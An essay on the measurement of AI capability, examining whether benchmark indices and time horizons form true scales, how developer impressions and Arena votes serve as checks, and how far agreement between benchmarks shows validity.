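In "General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis", posted on 4 August 2026, Gregory Lewis argues that researchers make two inferences when they read capability off a graph, one from a score to the trait that the test measures and another from that trait to what they care about. A ranking can still hold if these links are loose. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better. To compare the sizes of gaps, we would need both links to be almost as exact as laws.

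A measure with a good physical unit may still not be proportional to capability. Running speed is measured on a ratio scale, and fast runners tend to be better footballers, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Lewis thinks the same is true of time horizons. The time a person needs for a task grows very quickly as the task gets harder for them, so a tenfold difference in time may reflect a modest difference in ability. He suggests that the logarithm of the time horizon is closer to what people mean by capability.

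Lewis's most striking evidence compares two versions of one model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd. He admits that the estimates are very uncertain at this length, and that the update adds only about 40% to the horizon for 80% success. The argument is also weaker than it looks, because when a quantity keeps doubling, the latest doubling exceeds all the growth before it. Someone who wants to know the length of the jobs they can give a model might reasonably accept that the last update mattered most.

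Lewis accepts that people can sometimes put gaps in order of size, as when they say that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. But an interval scale requires much more than that.

Epoch, by contrast, says that the scale of its index, the ECI, is linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as time horizons, need not be linear in ECI.

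Within the model, Epoch's statement means that a given gain in capability multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor, whatever the starting capability. This is useful for predicting scores, and good enough data could show it to be false. But the factor differs between benchmarks with different slopes. A gain of two units multiplies the odds by about 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by about 55 on one with a slope of 2. Researchers could avoid this by using only benchmarks with the same slope, as in the Rasch model from psychological testing. Lewis replies that this would give them a proper scale of how well AI systems answer benchmark questions, but still not a scale of capability.

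If "impressive" refers to what people feel, the early evidence is against Epoch. When Ho and colleagues included older data, the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. Ho and colleagues suggest that data on the older models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller. Either could be true, but both explain away the mismatch between the scale and people's impressions, which are the only check on the scale's intervals under this meaning of "impressive".

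One reader of Lewis's essay suggested refitting the index with other common curves to see whether the apparent acceleration of 2024 survives, and scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis guessed that the acceleration would survive a change of curve, but said that he would not take this as proof that the index is sound. His criticisms concern the basic limits of such models and the vagueness of "AI capability", and he doubts that any statistical test could settle those. If the acceleration did not survive, he would count that as much stronger evidence against the index. This seems right, and it makes the test worth running.

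Another reader asked whether the exact shape matters if every measure shows rapid improvement. It matters to a forecaster who wants to extend a trend or find out whether it has bent. Someone choosing between two models only needs to know which ranks higher, and *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends showing how much better a model is by putting sample outputs side by side.

A third reader pointed out that even temperature can be a poor guide to what will happen. Heating water by five degrees makes little difference at 40 °C but turns it to steam at 98 °C. Similarly, even with a perfect interval scale of capability, we would not know at what score models become able to do a particular job.

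### Whether the order is secure

The order of models also depends on assumptions, though Lewis treats it as the safe part. Many researchers now use item response theory, a family of statistical models from human testing that works like Epoch's equation but treats each question separately. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same share of correct answers can then get different ability estimates. Suppose a test has two questions with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 1. One model answers only the two steeper questions correctly, and another answers only the other two correctly. Both score 50%, but the first gets a higher ability estimate because correct answers to steeper questions count for more.

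Estimates of capability can be wrong even when the curve is right. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, created artificial test results using three common versions of the theory, with questions and spreads of capability based on six real benchmarks. Because they had generated the data, they knew the true values and could check how well four estimation methods recovered them under 18,000 sets of conditions. The traditional methods could become impractical for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' capabilities did not follow a bell curve. Both problems often arise with AI benchmarks, which have many questions and few models, and the models' capabilities may cluster together.

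This test was generous, because real benchmarks may not follow any of the three versions. The result does not apply directly to the ECI, which uses average scores, but it means that researchers cannot rely on the order of models alone without checking that they have enough models.

AI models may also have no single order of capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. If one model is better at code and another at images, the index will still rank them, but the ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes.

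### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has made a similar complaint about psychological tests since at least 1990. Testers assume that a trait such as mathematical ability has a quantitative structure, with real distances between its levels, and then fit models that build in this assumption. The numbers these models produce are therefore not evidence that the trait is quantitative.

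Lewis describes a puzzle from Michell. Imagine a test so precise that everyone passes every question up to their own level and fails every question above it. The results would rank people but not show how far apart they are. In an ordinary test, those distances come from irregular results, where people sometimes fail easy questions and pass hard ones. It seems odd that making a test more precise should remove the distances from its scale. A defender can answer that the irregularity carries information, because it reflects differences in people's chances of success, such as 90% versus 60%, that a pass alone does not show. This answer works only if the irregularity comes from the ability itself, and not from slips or badly worded questions.

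Michell also argues that many human traits are ordinal by nature. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, separates this claim from the weaker one that a particular test fails to show the distances between levels of a trait. When Lewis suggests that capability is closer to the logarithm of the time horizon, he assumes that capability has such distances and that our measures distort them. If capability is ordinal by nature, it has no distances for a better scale to show.

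Michell's main example is a scale of how independently elderly people can live. One person may be able to climb stairs and bathe, another only to bathe, and a third to do neither. The first is more independent than the second, and the second more than the third. But climbing stairs and bathing are different kinds of ability, so Michell thinks it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. He says the same about mathematics, because the knowledge and skills needed to get from easy problems to moderate ones differ from those needed to get from moderate problems to very hard ones.

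Larroulet Philippi thinks this argument fails. If independence is just a set of abilities, it is not even ordinal. When one person can climb stairs but not bathe and another can bathe but not climb stairs, neither is more independent. More importantly, testers who hope for a quantitative scale can instead treat the trait as a theoretical quantity that helps to explain those abilities, as physicists treat temperature. Temperature also shows that a quantity does not have to behave like a substance that objects contain in larger or smaller amounts.

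This reply leaves open that capability could have a quantitative scale, but it does not show that anyone has one. Larroulet Philippi holds that positing a quantity makes sense only as part of a long-term effort to find laws that connect it with other quantities, and that such laws are missing for most human traits.

AI researchers have at least some candidate laws. Lewis mentions that pretraining loss falls regularly as models grow. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability on their scale rises with the logarithm of training compute in three families of Llama models. Ten times more compute added about 0.46 units in the Llama 2 family but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1, with four models in each. A law would need to be more stable across model families. Even a stable law would give only limited support for the logistic curve, since Dalton's temperature scale also made several laws simple, and physicists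 gave it up.

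## Informal impressions as a check on benchmarks

Researchers can't tell from scores alone which curve relates them to capability, so they also check whether a result fits what people notice when they use the models. People checked the first thermometers in a similar way, against what felt hot or cold to the touch. If impressions of AI models can serve the same purpose, benchmark designers have a starting point other than another benchmark.

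People rely on at least three kinds of impression. A researcher looks at a finished ranking and feels it is about right. A programmer who has worked with a model for months has a sense of what it can do and how much time it saves. A website can collect many quick votes on which of two answers is better and turn them into ratings.

### A ranking that looks right

Ho and colleagues relied on researchers' intuitions when they introduced the method behind the ECI. They wrote that its rankings broadly match users' experience, and that the top models and benchmarks are the ones they would expect from using models. They also treated the apparent agreement with expert opinion as a reason to think that a single number for capability is useful. Epoch AI calls the ranking plausible in its summary of the work.

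Informal impressions can catch large errors. If a mistake in the code had put GPT-4o-mini above GPT-5, anyone who had used both would have noticed. But most of the differences on the scale are too small for anyone to feel. GPT-5 is at 2.65, o3 and Grok 4 are at 2.51, o3-mini is at 2.29 and o1 is at 2.28. A user might well sense that GPT-5 is better than o1, but probably couldn't tell whether o3-mini belongs a hundredth of a unit above o1 or a hundredth below.

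Impressions are an even poorer guide to the size of the gaps between models. Ho and colleagues suggest that people who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 can treat the step between them as a unit, which puts o1-mini about half a step above GPT-4. But they say it is unclear how much to trust intuitions about such differences, or what to expect from a model two steps beyond today's best, so they also converted the scale into METR's time horizons.

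### What developers felt and what the clock showed

Someone who works with a model every day might be a better judge. In a randomized trial for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether programmers can tell how much time AI saves them (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

The trial had 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and completed 246 of them, which took about two hours each. Before each task, the developer predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and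 the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time on the tasks by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts who had read a description of the trial made less accurate predictions than the developers. On average, 34 economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and 54 machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

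The developers' predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about how AI affected the time either took. One possible reason is that developers do each task only once. A developer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without AI, so she can't check her guess about AI's effect against experience.

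The measurement also relied on the developers, who reported their own times. But they only had to report how long a job had taken, not imagine how long it would have taken under other conditions, and the researchers could compare their reports with screen recordings. Trusting the reported times over the developers' impressions therefore seems justified.

The study contradicted an impression of usefulness, which is not the same as capability. A model may be very capable and still slow down an expert who has to check its work. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown, and they warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

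### When the impression was the better guide

In the follow-up, the measured times turned out to be less trustworthy than the developers' impressions. METR (2026) reported on this second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now appeared to cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (15% faster to 9% slower). Both estimates were compatible with no effect.

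METR decided that these figures were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and could no longer say how long each task had taken.

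The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR concluded that the real speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. It based this partly on what developers said about their own work. The first trial had shown that such reports can be badly wrong, but METR relied on the developers' reports of which tasks they had withheld, not on their estimates of the speed-up. Withholding those tasks would bias the trial whether or not the developers were right about AI.

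The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer who took part describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The developer could believe that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of newer models.

Later evidence suggests that the speed-up is now large, at least in some places. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming each line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is a large one. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work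 when they could use AI, even though they were slower. Still, the code would have to be heavily padded to explain an eightfold increase.

These cases suggest that we should trust an instrument over an impression when we can see how the impression might have gone wrong and the instrument does not share that weakness. They also suggest that an impression can count as evidence against an instrument if it leads people to a fault they can confirm in some other way. When the difference between two models is very large, even a crude impression can reveal what a benchmark misses. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable. Anyone who tried both would notice the difference.

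### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known collection of impressions is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. AI companies have used similar methods. In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview from their time as researchers at Anthropic, Bowman and Schiefer describe asking contractors to choose between two answers and turning the choices into scores. They considered this method blunt, but found its scale convenient for comparing models.

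The share of votes that a model wins would be a poor rating, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to face. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. A computer looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A should win 76% of its votes against C, even if no visitor has compared the two.

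The formula uses the same logistic curve, with a rival model in place of a benchmark. Equal gaps in rating represent equal changes in the odds of winning a vote, but not necessarily equal differences in capability. The formula also places all models on a single scale, so their order can depend on the mix of prompts, just as the ECI's order can depend on the mix of benchmarks.

Votes have an advantage over the other kinds of impression because the visitor does not know which models wrote the answers. A famous name or a high published score can't sway the vote unless the visitor recognises a model by its style. Pooling many votes also averages out mistakes that differ from one visitor to the next. But if most visitors prefer longer answers whether or not they are better, more votes will make the ratings more precise without removing that bias.

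### Arena as a standard for other benchmarks

By 2024 many researchers treated Arena's ranking as the result that a good benchmark should reproduce. Li, Chiang and colleagues built Arena-Hard-Auto (usually shortened to Arena-Hard) on that basis in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). They took 200,000 prompts from Arena's visitors and sorted them into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then graded the prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and the expert knowledge required, and the team kept 500. To test a model, they had another model compare its answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. This cost about $20 per model, far less than collecting thousands of human votes.

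Li and colleagues validated Arena-Hard by its agreement with Arena. The abstract gives a correlation of 98.6%, and a comparison on 20 leading models gives a rank correlation of 93.2%. The second figure is only slightly higher than the 89.9% that an older benchmark, MT-Bench, reached on the same measure. But when the team gave credit only for pairs of models that both the benchmark and Arena could confidently put in the same order, Arena-Hard scored 90.9% and MT-Bench 26.6%. A benchmark can therefore correlate highly with the standard and still be nearly useless for telling similar models apart.

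These results were good evidence that Arena-Hard was a cheap substitute for Arena, but it measured capability only if Arena did. The two were also not independent, because the prompts in Arena-Hard came from Arena's visitors. If those visitors ask for an unusual mix of things, both rankings will reflect it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found serious problems with Arena itself, after examining two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. A few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

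Choosing the best result inflates a rating even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits ten identical versions and chance in the voting scatters their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten will be about 15 points above the true value. The gain is larger when the versions differ, and Singh and colleagues estimated that testing ten can add about 100 points. Some of that gain may be real, since the company may have found a better version. But a rival who can submit only one version can't pick the best of several results, so comparing the two ratings is unfair.

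Companies could also learn from the votes. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share from Arena from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have become better at what Arena's visitors ask for, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site. Arena-Hard would be a poor way to detect this because it uses the same kind of prompts.

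The organizers had also withdrawn 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Old and new models can share a scale only if there are enough comparisons to link them and the strength of each model stays the same. If visitors start asking harder questions after a model has gone, its rating still reflects the easier ones.

Several members of the team worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models less often than its rivals. This interest, which they disclose, is a reason to examine which complaints they chose to raise, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of picking the best of many results.

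When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put the model second. But Meta had earned that rating with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. When Arena's organizers added the released version, it came 32nd. The votes may have been sincere, since visitors did prefer the conversational version's answers. Tuning a model for conversation can therefore move it about thirty places, which is a serious problem for anyone who reads the ranking as an order of capability. Touch did not have this problem as a check on thermometers, because nobody was trying to make things feel warmer than they were.

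### Whether people agree about models

Touch was a useful starting point for thermometry because people broadly agree about what feels hotter. Everyone finds boiling water hotter than ice. Critics of the comparison with AI object that people's intuitions about models differ much more, since some think models are revolutionary and others think they are a fad.

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions about AI (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while other American workers expected 28%. Some of what sounds like disagreement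 about today's models may therefore be disagreement about future ones.

This is some reason to start from impressions, but it supports only part of what a benchmark needs. The survey was about AI in general, so we can't infer from it whether people would rank particular models the same way. People also reported different experiences. Among those who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of the public.

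Both groups could be right about this, because they do different work and have different skills. Schiefer said that getting a language model to do something valuable depends on a "big tower of intuition" that is probably specific to one's setup, and that he had to prompt GPT-4 and Claude quite differently. Bowman added that if his team failed to get a model to do something, he would not be very confident that the model couldn't do it. So two people can try the same model and honestly report different abilities. Giving everyone the same tasks and instructions could resolve this, but it would turn their impressions into something close to a benchmark.

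### Whether impressions are independent of published scores

Agreement between people is weaker evidence if they took their opinions from the same source. People felt heat long before anyone had a thermometer, so their first impressions of it could not have come from thermometer readings. But companies usually publish a model's scores on the day they release it, so many users see the scores before they try the model. Epoch AI says that the ranking on its scale matches "our intuitions from evaluations and using these models in practice". If some of those intuitions came from evaluations, the ranking matches them partly because both are based on benchmark scores.

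Published results may also change what people report about their own work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent thought AI had made their work about three times as fast and, depending on the question, 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff lowered their estimates towards the truth because they knew about the 2025 trial, but says they may have lowered them too far or may do different work.

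The other respondents' estimates may have needed some correction. Seven of them claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, so enthusiasts may also have been overrepresented.

Expectations can persist even after considerable experience. In the 2025 trial, the developers' final estimate of the time saved was much closer to their initial expectation than to the actual result. If expectations shape other users' impressions in the same way, a benchmark's agreement with those impressions may only mean that its results match the model's reputation.

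Arena's blind votes largely avoid the influence of reputation, but companies can train their models to win those votes. A better check would have users try unnamed models on their own work and record how they rank them before anyone publishes scores. Researchers could then compare that ranking with the benchmark's, and the two might disagree. The check would still detect only differences that users can notice. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models are within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than half a year of progress.

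## Agreement between benchmarks as evidence

When two models are nearly equal, most users can't tell which is better, but a benchmark with enough questions may separate them. Benchmark designers therefore often check a new benchmark against older ones and count agreement as evidence that the new one is valid.

Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence the more likely they were to agree anyway. Regnault learned something from comparing mercury thermometers because they could disagree, and did. If almost any two benchmarks put models in a similar order, we learn little from finding another pair that does.

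### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have the same problem with tests of people. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that tests of the same attribute should agree with one another (convergent validity) and that tests of different attributes should agree less (discriminant validity). They also wanted researchers to measure each attribute by several methods, to find out whether the agreement came from the attribute or from the method.

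Suppose a research group has two reasoning benchmarks and two knowledge benchmarks. One of each is multiple-choice, and the other asks for written answers. The group can then compare two kinds of correlation:

| Same ability, different format | Different ability, same format | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The benchmarks measure two distinct abilities |
| High | High | Something general drives all the scores, such as overall ability or the age of the models |
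| Low | High | The format drives the scores |
| Low | Low | Some benchmarks are unreliable, or each label covers several separate abilities |

Only the first pattern supports the labels, and it does not prove them correct. Two benchmarks that both depend on following long instructions would agree with each other and differ from tests of knowledge, whatever their designers called them.

### Nearly all benchmarks agree

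Epoch AI measured the agreement among 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. For two benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, it was 0.79, and for two in different categories it was 0.68. (The notes on the analysis count 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 matters more than the high median. Suppose the new reasoning benchmark correlates at 0.73 with an established one. That is a little low for two reasoning benchmarks and a little high for a reasoning benchmark and a coding one, so it is weak evidence of what the new one measures. Epoch treats the general agreement as a reason to combine benchmarks into a single index. This is sensible for summarising overall benchmark performance, but the same agreement makes it hard to show that any one benchmark measures a particular ability.

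Even the 0.79 correlation may reflect only what the Epoch Capabilities Index measures. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90, so we would expect two benchmarks with nothing else in common to correlate at about 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. This estimate is rough because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks, which raises the 0.90.

Much of the agreement could come from the age of the models. If two benchmarks both rank all five models from 2025 above all five from 2022, but their orders within each group are unrelated, their rank correlation across all ten models would still average about 0.76, which is higher than Epoch's median.

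Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart can inflate the correlation between benchmarks. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

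### Fifty-six benchmarks and their labels

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks behave as expected from their labels. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities and are labeled reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarization. The other 39 test safety and are divided among seven labels, including bias, refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests) and over-refusal (whether it declines harmless ones). The team labeled each benchmark according to what its creators said it measured.

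Each model answered up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark. The team then dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one and four whose results seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers, leaving 48.

The researchers compared benchmarks in two ways. First, they correlated the benchmarks' rankings of models. Second, for each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the models' individual answers and tried to predict which of them were correct, first by giving each model one ability for both benchmarks and then by giving it a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two abilities predict much better than one, the benchmarks probably measure different things.

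The capability benchmarks passed the convergent test but mostly failed the discriminant one, because only summarization was distinct from the other abilities. Rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated about as strongly across the two labels as within them. Treating the abilities as separate improved predictions by an average of 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, and 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so by this measure a reasoning benchmark had slightly more in common with a knowledge benchmark than with another reasoning benchmark.

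Many safety benchmarks failed the convergent test. Correlations between benchmarks that shared the label refusal, safety detection or bias were often close to zero or negative. Because a label may cover several things that need not go together, Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these benchmarks are bad. They draw a comparison with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that need not correlate. Still, a company's good result on one bias benchmark gives little reason to expect a good result on another.

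### Benchmarks that fit another label better

The team also tested whether each benchmark correlated more strongly with others under its own label or with those under a different one. When they used the accuracy score from BBQ, a bias benchmark, its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. This ambiguity matters because companies often publish BBQ's accuracy score as the only bias result for a new model.

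DecodingTrust-Fair, also a bias benchmark, fitted the knowledge label better, by 0.14. In this test, a model predicts from someone's age, education, race and other attributes whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and it scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore score worse. The evidence is weaker than for BBQ, because Desai and colleagues had a reason from earlier research to suspect BBQ but chose DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing in the same data that it correlated with knowledge.

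OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, passed easily. Its correlations with other over-refusal benchmarks were 0.52 to 0.62 stronger than its correlations with reasoning, knowledge and comprehension benchmarks.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks give nearly opposite rankings. The team treats this as a success for discriminant validity, but both benchmarks may instead measure a single trait, a readiness to refuse, which raises one score and lowers the other. Using separate abilities for the two improved the predictions by 0.062, far more than for other pairs of labels. Part of that improvement may reflect only the direction of scoring, because a single ability can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions.

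### When the format matters more than the ability

Campbell and Fiske worried that tests would agree because they used the same method, and this seems to happen with benchmarks. Desai and colleagues compared bias benchmarks that have separate versions for gender and race. A benchmark's gender version agreed more with its own race version than with another benchmark's gender version.

They then examined the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks together. A shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether a language model grades them, a shared label no longer predicted the correlation. Format and label are hard to separate completely because benchmarks with the same label often use the same format.

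In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) report that some of the models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came close to last when they had to choose how a passage on the same subject continues. Someone looking for a model that knows about Hinduism could therefore pick a different one depending on which type of question they used.

### Agreement as a test of quality

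Despite these problems, researchers have begun to grade benchmarks by how well they agree with others. In *Benchmark²*, Qian and colleagues give each benchmark an overall grade based on its agreement with other benchmarks, its consistency with model size, and how far it spreads models out.

AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had the lowest agreement of all 15 benchmarks, at 0.52. The other four maths benchmarks scored between 0.70 and 0.76. The team would have rejected AIME if they had judged benchmarks by agreement alone, but it received the highest overall grade because it did very well on the other two measures.

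Nine of the eleven models in this comparison are also related to one another, although Qian and colleagues describe their four families as distinct lines of development. Two of the families are versions of Qwen, and a third consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. If Qwen's training data favours some kinds of question, this can affect the agreement between benchmarks throughout the study.

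*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* uses agreement to validate a method for a future in which people can no longer write hard enough questions or check whole answers. In this method, models write questions for one another and look for mistakes in the answers. People judge only specific claims of error, for example by checking whether a counterexample works. In the trial, eight models produced 352 maths questions and 2,464 answers.

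The resulting scores agree closely with established maths benchmarks, but the eight models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so almost any maths test would rank them similarly. The comparison also covers only questions that people can still write and check. Mercury and air thermometers agreed well at moderate temperatures but diverged outside that range, and the new method could similarly diverge from the benchmarks once people can no longer follow the maths. In a check that needs no other benchmark, scores the team fitted to some of the questions predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for a prediction that ignored which models were involved. This shows that the scores are consistent, but not that they measure mathematical ability.

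In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks of software work. Each agent had 16 hours to produce about 50 tasks and a program to score them. It could see how seven models had scored on the expensive benchmark, and could try its own tasks on those models as often as it liked. The team then tested each substitute on those seven models and three others.

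DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified ordered 14 of 20 pairs of familiar models correctly. It ordered only 3 of the 22 pairs that included an unfamiliar model correctly, when chance would give about 11. Other substitutes did better on unfamiliar models, but none of the ten ordered more than 69% of all pairs correctly. A benchmark's agreement with the rankings its designer used to build it is therefore poor evidence that it will rank the next model correctly.

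Agreement with the original benchmark is the right standard for a cheap substitute, which only has to give the same results for less money. A benchmark that claims to measure reasoning has to do more than agree with another benchmark.

### What a benchmark of something new should look like

If a benchmark measures an ability that older ones miss, it should disagree with them to some extent. A rule that rewards agreement would penalize it. But a badly made benchmark also disagrees with the others, so designers need a way to tell whether the disagreement comes from measuring a new ability or from noise.

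A new benchmark's designers can first check its reliability by writing two sets of questions by the same method and correlating models' scores on them. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, and two versions of an old benchmark also correlate at 0.9. If the old and new benchmarks measured exactly the same ability, random error would still limit the correlation between them to about 0.9, the square root of 0.9 × 0.9. A correlation of 0.6 would then be too low for random error to explain, and the new benchmark would probably measure something different. If the two new sets correlated at only 0.4, random error alone would lower the correlation with the old benchmark to 0.6, so that result would not be evidence that the new benchmark measures a different ability.

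The new thing that a benchmark measures could still be trivial, such as skill with an odd answer format. Designers make a better case if they say in advance how the new scores should relate to the old ones. Over-refusal benchmarks are meant to catch models that do well on refusal benchmarks by refusing too much. Their designers could therefore expect some models to do well on one kind of benchmark and badly on the other, as Desai and colleagues found.

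*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* reports a correlation of 0.69 between models' skill at writing hard questions and their skill at answering them. This may mean that the two are distinct abilities, but with only eight models, the correlation could easily have been higher or lower by chance.

### How benchmarks come to share errors

Benchmarks can agree with one another and all be inaccurate, because the models they test learn from much of the same text and companies train them by similar methods. If many models have been trained on exam questions from the internet, their scores will rise on every benchmark that resembles those exams. Those benchmarks will agree even if the models have improved much less at other kinds of work.

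Designers also choose questions to suit the models they have. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them, so designers tend to replace it. Zhu and colleagues instructed their agents to do this, and Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that no longer separated models. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that the benchmarks in use at any time are those that separate the models of that time.

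Choosing which benchmark questions to keep can make the same models look further apart. Qian and colleagues shortened their 15 benchmarks to about 35% of the questions, which they selected using their own measures of quality. The gap between the average scores of the largest and smallest DeepSeek models grew from about 35 points on the full benchmarks (63.1% and 28.5%) to more than 62 points on the shortened ones (77.7% and 15.2%).

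Benchmarks can also agree because of how their questions were selected. If designers remove questions on which a supposedly weaker model beats a stronger one, the remaining questions will tend to reproduce the ranking the designers assumed.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Two well-known measures of AI progress began to rise faster in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index before April 2024, and about 15 a year after that. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. If the two measures are independent, each makes the other's result more credible.

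Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of the time horizon and reported an R² of 0.85, meaning that a straight line explains 85% of the variation. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. But any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly. It would be more informative to know whether the models that score above the trend on one measure also score above it on the other.

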